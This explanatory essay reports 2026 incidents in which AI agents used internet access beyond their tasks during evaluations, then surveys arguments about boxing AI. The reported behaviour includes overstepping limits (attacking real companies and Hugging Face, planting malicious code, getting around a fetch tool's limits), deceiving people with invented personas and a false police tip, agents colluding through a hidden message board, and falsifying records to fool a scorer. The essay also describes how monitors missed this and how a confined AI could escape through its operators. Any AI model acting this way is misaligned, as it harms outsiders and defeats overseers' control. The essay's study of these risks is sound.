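
In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks it uses to measure models' hacking skills. It asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a network, and ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, the institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools.

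In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent did something on the internet outside its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 in total, and one to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35. The other five models kept to the task in all 44 of their runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project (software whose code anyone can read and offer to change). It then invented several people to pressure the real person who maintained the project. It also sent messages and files to other people to get them to run harmful code, and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it did all this to complete the challenge.

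The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The person in charge of the project refused the change. A member of the public suspected that some of the agent's code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. That sandbox, which was not AISI's, limited the harm. AISI admits that in several cases the agent nearly succeeded and the outcome depended on people being alert.

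The unauthorized activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped every run and isolated the machines. GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of this had happened, then helped remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users they had contacted. The general security monitoring that detected this wasn't designed to follow the test as it ran, so an agent could act against strangers for up to three days before anyone intervened.

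In AISI's setup, sandboxes separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the agents were free to use the internet. All the trouble occurred on the internet, and none in the institute's other systems. This is consistent with the case for isolation, but it doesn't test how strong the sandboxes were, because none of the agents tried to break out.

The open connection also let the runs influence each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore not independent, and they do not show that the model misbehaves about a fifth of the time. Most of the 19 unauthorized actions AISI counted came from one agent's long effort. Offline sandboxes would have protected strangers and made the results easier to interpret.

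Some causes of the agents' misbehavior had nothing to do with internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Better prompts would probably have prevented some of the misbehavior, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

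AISI once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and says it did not review that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access for an evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI also says that good containment shouldn't depend on a model respecting its limits. According to Anthropic, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests by October 23.

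### The false tip to Philadelphia police

AISI's agents were at least supposed to hack something, if only a simulation. Other agents caused trouble during much more ordinary work, as the company reported on October 9 in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report groups the incidents into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
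- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- It got hold of data that was available only for a fee or with an access code.
- It got around limits in the tool that it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and considered the incidents much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

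The best-known incident happened on July 18. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's message, which began, "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to remember someone in the area who matched the description, although the page did not describe the killer.

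The tip did not reach an investigator. Philadelphia police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it only after Anthropic told them about it on October 7, more than 11 weeks after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives might have spent days searching for a witness who didn't exist.

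How Anthropic supervised evaluations at the time helps explain the delay. In August Anthropic acknowledged that it had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally used software to review only a sample of the records afterwards. Filling in forms on random web pages probably didn't look like a high-risk activity. The incidents came to light in a review that began in July.

The instructions also didn't forbid submitting a form, although Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The greenhouse owner's list of prohibitions would have the same kind of gap. A more complete list would not necessarily have been enough, because in a separate incident, according to Fortune, Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before that step.

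### Why Anthropic suspended live internet access

When Anthropic reported these incidents, it also announced that it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In August it had still allowed exceptions for tests that needed the internet. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said the suspension would last until it had confirmed that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these."

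*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company also cited its alignment training as a reason, since it considered that training still insufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. In most of the incidents, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely.

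The most modest argument for containment is that switching off internet access takes effect at once, whereas better training could take months and might not work. Anthropic said, in effect, that it couldn't yet supervise its models well enough when they used the internet during tests, though it didn't say they should never use it.

According to the headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the suspension will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, which is a stricter condition than the one Anthropic set. If a monitor detects a false tip a minute after an agent sends it to the police, the police still have the tip. To protect outsiders, the monitor has to stop the action before it takes effect. Anthropic had already built software of this kind to block attempts to escape from a test environment. Escape attempts may be easier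 to recognize than forms an agent shouldn't submit, since agents routinely fill in forms for good reasons.

The suspension covers evaluations but not Anthropic's products, which can still browse the live web. Anthropic therefore needs other ways to learn how its models behave online before releasing them, and tests on saved or simulated pages are less realistic.

### When a narrower permission would have been enough

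Full isolation would have prevented every outside effect in AISI's test and in the evaluations that Anthropic reviewed, because the agents acted entirely through their internet connections. It would also have prevented some of the agents' work, since Haiku could not have performed tasks on random web pages unless Anthropic had supplied copies of them. A less drastic restriction would sometimes have been enough to prevent the outside effects.

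| What the agents did | A narrower permission | Would it have prevented the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed malicious code and sent messages to strangers | Downloading approved tools, with no way to post anything | Very probably |
| Left messages and accounts for other agents | The same | Very probably |
| Sent the false tip and other sensitive forms | Reading live pages without submitting forms | Yes, if software enforced it |
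| Ran commands on an outside server | Reading a stored copy of the web | Yes, but a ban on forms might not have been enough |
| Reached paid or restricted data | Reading a stored copy of the web | Yes, but permission to read live pages would not have prevented it |
| Got around limits in the tool for fetching pages | The agents already had a narrower permission | No |

AISI's test is the clearest case for giving agents narrower internet access. The agents needed the internet only to download tools, so AISI could have installed the tools they were most likely to need in advance or allowed downloads from an approved collection. An allowlist of websites would have been less reliable because many such tools are on GitHub, where the agent also proposed its malicious code. AISI would have had to control what the agents could do on GitHub as well as whether they could reach it. It already used finer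 network controls like these in all its other evaluations.

Restricting Haiku's internet access could almost as clearly have prevented the false tip to the police. Haiku needed to see web pages and perhaps type into them, but it didn't need to send the police anything. Software could have let it fill in the form and then discarded the form instead of submitting it.

The case in the table's last row counts most against narrow permissions, because Anthropic had already limited what the fetching tool could do and Claude found a way around the limits. A narrow permission still leaves a connection open, and the software that enforces the limits could make a mistake in handling any permitted use.

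## Why did AI systems meant to be offline reach the internet in 2026?

OpenAI's sandboxes had a narrow permission of this kind in July 2026, when the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents could contact only the internal service that supplied their software packages, but they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Anthropic's models, which broke into other organizations' systems during tests, had no barrier to get past. Anthropic thought the test environment was offline, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left it connected.

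| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended barrier | No internet access from the sandboxes, and no contact between agents | No internet access from the test environment |
| General cause | Flaws in a trusted service that was itself online | An open connection that neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew about |
| Outside effect | Agents ran their own programs on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code | Models broke into outside systems in four separate incidents |
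| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review of old records |
| First response | OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the main model's weights and delayed training runs | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and notified the organizations affected |

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI traces its incident to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI hadn't given these agents any way to communicate, but they gradually turned the service into a message board. On May 26, an agent used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both the messaging and the internet access late that month.

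According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the next warning came a month later, on June 27, when a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided that the test didn't need to stop.

On July 4 the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The security team opened an investigation the next day, removed some exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. But the people leading the response didn't know agents had been talking to each other through it, so they treated the problem as an ordinary security fault and let the tests resume. By July 8 the agents were back online and had a new message board.

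The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face shut them out and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's investigators traced an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's own network to the agents. They linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, and OpenAI announced the link on July 21.

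By then the agents had also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they had administrator access to a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Outside OpenAI and Hugging Face, they had taken over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used accounts on a few other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

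OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. It also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running it on these tests. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be a little generous, since OpenAI made the calculation in August, when it already knew what to look for.

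### Tasks that no model had solved

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to use a particular flaw in a program to get a hidden piece of text. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so the trouble came overwhelmingly from agents that were stuck.

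Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, but those agents rarely concluded that they should stop. As they put in more effort, some turned to riskier strategies.

Their training may have encouraged this. Axios reported that during one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken, and that some received rewards for results they got this way. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and earned a high score.

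OpenAI thinks the communication between agents had a similar origin. It trains some models to work in teams and gives them a tool for messaging each other. It believes that agents without the tool kept the habit of collaborating and found other ways to do it.

### How the agents behaved

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, few agents refused, and more than 90% of those active on the board took part.

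Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer. The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had got each task's hidden text, and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the models were after the test's solutions, but they hardly needed them. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct text for any task without solving it.

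OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check. The agents could have handed in their answers days earlier and received the same score.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they generally recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. One hesitated because it had no permission to harm real systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO", as if that were permission. A few refused. One called the break-in "clearly unethical" and stayed out, and others took steps to stop a transfer of private data.

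Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents whose records they examined wanted to tamper with those records, and that about 7% of the records contained deliberately falsified entries. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests. Judging by their reasoning, the agents meant to mislead the scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring, but a false record still misleads anyone who relies on it.

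The limits of the inquiry are good reason to treat these findings as provisional. The three researchers, who took no payment, had six days on site, and OpenAI limited their inquiry to events up to July 13, which excluded most of the break-in at OpenAI itself. Their remit did not include judging the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

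A less common problem was that there was far too much text for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. The same model was responsible for about 5% of the activity under investigation, and an internal research model was responsible for almost all the rest. The investigators caught the copies making mistakes and interpreting the agents' behavior too charitably. They saw no sign that the copies had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

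### The connection that nobody knew about

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, and within a day it had found three incidents in six runs. Anthropic told the affected organizations on July 27, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything.

The contractor, Irregular, had built all the tests involved. Claude's task in each was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

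In August, while gathering material for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found records that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. In September, Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

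| Model | What it did outside the test | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into another organization's system and read one person's personal information | The run used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
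| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The run timed out |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system | The model recognized a real company and stopped |

The wide search is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain dozens of similar, undetected break-ins. It isn't conclusive, partly because Anthropic relied on Claude to recognize Claude's misconduct.

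As at OpenAI, most of the trouble started when a model got stuck. Opus 4.7 attacked its proper target for most of a long run without finding the text. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because of a configuration error. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other things to attack.

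### Meta and Google

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, as Axios reported in August. Google confirmed a case of its own, which The Indian Express reported in September 2026 under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Four leading developers were affected, so one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation. There may be other cases that nobody has found. Anthropic's oldest incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the company might never have looked for it without OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic has urged other developers to run similar searches. Until they do, the lack of reports from them is weak evidence that they had no incidents.

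### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In its view, Claude had been misinformed about its situation, and it was arguably reasonable for a model that believed it was offline to assume that a real company was part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the most recent of the three models then known to be involved, had stopped on its own when it realized its target was real.

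By September Anthropic had changed its mind about much of this. It said it shouldn't have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its researchers had since restarted the models from chosen points in the original runs, sometimes after editing what the models had seen, to find out what would change their behavior.

Mythos 5 performed worst. The researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the system to be real in about 1% of its actions. So it could interpret the evidence, but it did so very differently when it had a task to finish.

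Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did. The researchers returned it to the moment just before it committed to publishing the harmful package and made the surroundings look more obviously real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

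Reminders of the task's limits also wore off quickly. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after it had taken three more steps.

The research model backed off in its original run after recognizing a real company, but when the researchers restarted it from the point of recognition, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the original result may have been lucky. Given more actions, the model might still have stopped, since even a small chance of stopping at each step will probably lead to a stop eventually if each decision is roughly independent of the last.

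Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but acted on the assumption that it had agreed to take part. Further proof that the company was real therefore didn't change the model's behavior, and it acted against the company in about two-thirds of reruns either way. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of what remained was only reading pages. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

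Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved the two kinds of misalignment it had suspected in August, recklessness and motivated reasoning, which it now called biased reasoning. The evidence is strong for Mythos 5 and weaker for Opus 4.7, which responded well once somebody told it what it wasn't allowed to do. All the reruns began partway through a run, when the model had often been carrying out attacks for hours, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to stop a model than of how likely it is to start.

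To study that, Anthropic built simulated tests that a model could solve only by going outside its task. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the situation was fake, which was true in these tests. It's hard to know what they would do if they mistook a real network for a simulation, the mistake that caused the original trouble.

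A choice Anthropic made during training probably contributed. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practiced on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. Early evidence suggested that this practice made the model lazy, and employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one, a decision it now considers a mistake.

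Claude could reach those companies because the connection was open, and Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. But misalignment explains why Claude kept attacking them despite what it saw, so a developer who fixes only the connection still has a model that will use the next gap. The researchers who studied the OpenAI incident similarly warned that better security controls alone won't prevent more such incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

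### No sign of a wish to escape

All of these models used the internet to look for answers, rather than breaking out to pursue aims of their own. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to evade oversight.

OpenAI's agents came closest to having a wider aim. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information because these might be useful to the group. Some risked failing their tasks to run experiments for the others. One noted in its reasoning, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." But the group was still trying to beat the test, and as far as anyone can tell from the records, it would have had no use for what it had collected once the test ended.

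Wijk and colleagues didn't examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because that question was outside their agreement with OpenAI. The agents still intruded on Hugging Face's servers, so their lack of a sinister motive made little difference to the company.

### Where the isolation was weak

In both companies' cases, the network barrier was almost the only safeguard, because the testers had switched off the usual filters against hacking and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to step in. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

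A second layer has to be independent of the first, and of the model. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews records after the event and found that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Reading the model's reasoning exposed a lot at OpenAI, where the agents wrote quite openly about cheating, but it works badly when a model has reasoned its way to a false conclusion.

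Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked every route to the internet before the tests began. A few attempts to connect from inside the test environment could have revealed the problem, and this is probably the easiest fix available. OpenAI had tested its sandboxes, but its agents used previously unknown flaws that an ordinary check of the settings would not have found.

OpenAI's weakness was the trusted service, much as Lampson would have expected. All the sandboxes shared it, so it connected them to each other as well as to the internet. The connection between sandboxes may have mattered as much as the internet access. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group of agents achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have done alone. Agents could post the flaws they found for hundreds of others to see, and pass on their work when they ran out of time.

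At Anthropic, the corresponding weakness was a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. Anthropic wrote the instructions that told Claude it was offline, and each company was mistaken about what the other had arranged. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible. That is a sensible rule for any developer that uses contractors, because a contractor can't retrain the model, and the developer has to ask how the contractor's machines are set up.

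Finally, people found out too late. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, but the company took weeks to months to discover them. OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face about a week after the attack ended. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. On July 11, hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of learning it was possible, so 30 minutes might be fast enough, provided someone recognizes the alert as severe. In June, an alert came two weeks before the break-in, but the staff who looked into it let the test continue.

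## Can an AI with no network connection still have influence?

Even if a developer fixed all these weaknesses and ran an AI on computers with no connection to any outside network, the AI could still influence the world if somebody read its answers and acted on them. People can carry software across an air gap by plugging in infected USB drives, as they probably did with Stuxnet, the worm that slowed Iran's uranium enrichment. But the AI could have influence through its answers even if nobody did that, and it couldn't send a message, copy itself elsewhere or control another machine.

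An AI with no network connection has no influence if nobody reads its answers. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it isn't hard to stop an AI from affecting anything, for instance by burying its computers in a dozen meters of concrete and never letting anyone near them. But nobody would pay to build an AI and then bury it. A developer who isolates an AI still wants answers from it, so at least one person has to read them.

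### Vinge's argument against confinement

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in the 1980s that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use what they produced. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

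At that ratio, one second for the masters is eleven and a half days for the prisoner. Reading a 300-word message takes most people a little over a minute, which gives the prisoner about two years to plan the next one. It could spend five years on an escape plan in less than three minutes of the masters' time.

The argument makes assumptions about speed, time and trust. A millionfold advantage in speed is very large. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, the prisoner would get less than two hours to plan while its masters read for a minute. Thinking faster also doesn't give the prisoner more information. It learns how its masters react only when they reply, and they reply at their own pace, so in a two-hour conversation it might get 50 replies, like anyone else. A plan to manipulate particular people is hard to perfect without trying parts of it on them, much as Lee argued about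 biology and war.

Vinge's essay gives another reason to doubt that speed is enough. He asks whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. His point was that a true superintelligence would be much more than a fast human, and presumably harder to confine. But the example also suggests that extra time doesn't help a mind solve a problem beyond its abilities, and a confined AI that is fast but only human-level might face such a problem.

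Vinge assumes that the prisoner keeps thinking while its masters read. A language model in a chatbot doesn't, because it computes only while it is producing a reply. AI agents can work continuously for many hours, but their operators can limit how long they run. If Vinge's numbers were right, that limit would have to be very short. He expected such a mind to burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but by his numbers, three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years to think.

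Trust is the assumption most likely to hold. The advice frees the prisoner only if the masters follow it without foreseeing the result. They could refuse to follow any advice, but then they would have no reason to keep the prisoner. They only have to find the advice good enough to use, even if they distrust the prisoner's intentions. People consult an AI because they expect to use what it tells them.

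Vinge also assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. The AI systems that reached the internet in 2026 showed no sign of wanting freedom for its own sake, but a system could give harmful advice for other reasons, including a badly chosen goal.

### The case for an oracle

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the most natural version of Drexler's idea, an oracle AI, which only answers questions. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the reasons more briefly.

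Lacking a body does limit an AI to some extent, because physically confining an oracle rules out many kinds of escape. An oracle without machinery could use none of the countless escape routes that a superintelligence could find with access to a factory. The companion paper prefers crude barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals inside a concrete bunker, to clever ones. An oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock, but it "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs".

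People would also find it easier to agree on what a safe oracle is. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would each want an AI that acts by itself to follow their own values, but they could all accept that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers questions accurately. However, an accurate answer can still mislead by leaving something out.

The companion paper describes people as the weak point because a well-built box leaves no other way out. An oracle could offer its operators a world without poverty, disease or death, so good intentions would be no protection. It could study each operator's weaknesses and exploit rivalries between them. It could give them valuable technology with a hidden flaw or, without deceiving anyone, become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off.

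The paper proposes extra safeguards, but none of them is complete. For example, operators could restrict the oracle to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer would carry about 1.6 bits of information, so the oracle would need roughly 10,000 answers to spell out a 300-word message. That would make it much harder for the oracle to charm anybody. But it could still influence events through its answers, since a false "no" at the right moment might end a promising line of research.

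Operators could also check a random sample of the oracle's answers, chosen after it has given them so that it can't predict which ones they will check. If all 1,000 answers in a sample were correct, the operators could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in every 1,000 of the oracle's answers were wrong. But this works only for questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and an oracle that lied once in 100,000 answers, when it mattered most, would probably pass.

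Another safeguard is to put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, since a lie would work only if they all told the same one. This requires keeping them apart, which OpenAI failed to do with its agents in 2026. The oracles must also be quite different from each other, because copies of one model might give the same wrong answer without any contact.

The companion paper argues that further work on confinement is likely to add little, because people probably already know how to do it, and that work on the oracle's motives would help more. The incidents of 2026 suggest that this view of confinement was too optimistic. But the paper is right that even a perfect box leaves the operators exposed to whatever the oracle tells them.

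### The AI-box role-plays

Armstrong's group had some evidence that a person could talk an operator into opening the box. It came from a series of role-plays by Yudkowsky. He kept meeting people who said they would simply refuse to let an AI out, so he offered to play the AI while they played its gatekeeper. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky paid the gatekeeper a small sum if he failed to persuade them to release him.

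After the first two games, he wrote down rules for future players:

- The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats, though anything is allowed within the story.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or just saying no.
- The release has to be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count.
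- The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and can't consult anybody.
- Neither player ever reveals what they said, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky won the first game, against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and the second, against David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake. In the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three later games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first of these and lost the other two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

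He has never explained how he won, except to say that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way". He keeps the arguments secret because people who read a winning one would say that it wouldn't have worked on them, and would go on believing that nothing could. But the secrecy also means that nobody else can tell why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have been persuaded by a brilliant argument, or they may have decided that letting him win would teach people a useful lesson about AI, in which case the results would tell us very little about how an operator would behave with a real AI.

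Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample of possible operators, three releases in five games would be compatible with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because at first he played only against people who seriously proposed to box a superhuman AI and couldn't imagine how it would persuade them. The later gatekeepers struck him as merely curious.

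Other people have since played the game, with mixed results. One player described a defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. Players choose whether to publish their accounts, and a surprising release makes a better story than two hours of refusals, so nobody can work out a success rate from them.

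The games show that a person who sincerely expects to refuse may still give in. They can't show how often this would happen, and they differ from real containment in ways that could have made giving in more or less likely. The gatekeepers knew that no AI would escape, so they risked very little by giving in. But they only had to resist a human for a few hours, whereas a real gatekeeper might have to resist a superintelligence for months.

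The game also gives one gatekeeper the sole power to release the AI, which makes it easier for the AI than a careful developer would. Yudkowsky suggested testing other arrangements, such as a committee that has to agree, or a gatekeeper who can physically release the AI but isn't authorized to. These would be closer to the proposal that nobody who talks to an AI should be able to connect it to the internet. He didn't have time to run these tests himself.

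In another way, the rules are too hard on the AI. The AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape, because the gatekeeper has to decide to release the AI. In real life, accepting the blueprint might be a more likely mistake than deliberately releasing the AI.

### Alice and the AI's instructions

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with no network connection can still affect the world through a person who follows its instructions. Suppose the AI can talk to only one person, whom they call Alice, and its developers want it to invent technology that no human could invent. Alice mixes the chemicals, orders the parts and assembles them as the AI tells her. She can't fully understand what she is making, because people who understood it well enough to make it wouldn't have needed the AI. In effect, she serves as the AI's arms and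 legs. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people misunderstand this usual argument against boxing an AI by assuming that it depends on a superhuman AI manipulating a suspicious gatekeeper, although they believe that such an AI could do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a box can't make an AI both safe and useful, because the AI could also do harm through any channel that lets it do good. They think alignment could work in principle, because an AI that wanted good outcomes would give Alice instructions worth following.

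Alice doesn't break any rules, so the usual protections against a gullible operator don't help. Requiring a second person's approval would catch a request for an internet connection, but it probably wouldn't catch a flaw in the design for a new material, since the second person understands the design no better than Alice does. Training her to resist persuasion wouldn't help either, because the AI doesn't have to persuade her to do anything beyond her job, which is to build what it designs.

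However, Alice can ask what a step is for, show the plan to an expert, build a small version first, or stop, so she isn't just a pair of arms and legs. Likewise, the greenhouse owner can notice that the offline agent's new watering times would double the amount of water, and ignore them. The argument is strong if the person carrying out the instructions can't check them, but much weaker otherwise.

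### Answers that people can check without trusting the AI

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. Suppose Alice asks which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,051. Finding 83 and 97 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm the answer in seconds, whether it came from a mathematician or a hostile superintelligence.

Mathematical proofs can work in much the same way. Someone writes the claim in the formal language of a proof assistant, such as Lean. The AI then writes a proof as a long series of small steps. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Alice has to trust Lean and make sure that the formal claim matches what she meant to ask, but she doesn't have to trust the AI or follow its reasoning.

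AI systems already produce important results that people check in this way. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes a report on a system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. On the third day of its run, the system had a complete proof that Lean accepted. It then improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version. Nothing in this process requires an internet connection, so a boxed AI could do the same.

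This is a good reply to the claim that usefulness and safety always conflict. But it covers only whether a proof is correct, and a correct proof could still affect its reader. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a 2010 post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a brilliant genie that hates humanity, in a bottle whose filter can block or change anything the genie says. The filter might let through only valid proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unproved claim about prime numbers. Christiano pointed out that a valid proof could also contain a coded threat that frightened its readers into giving the genie more power.

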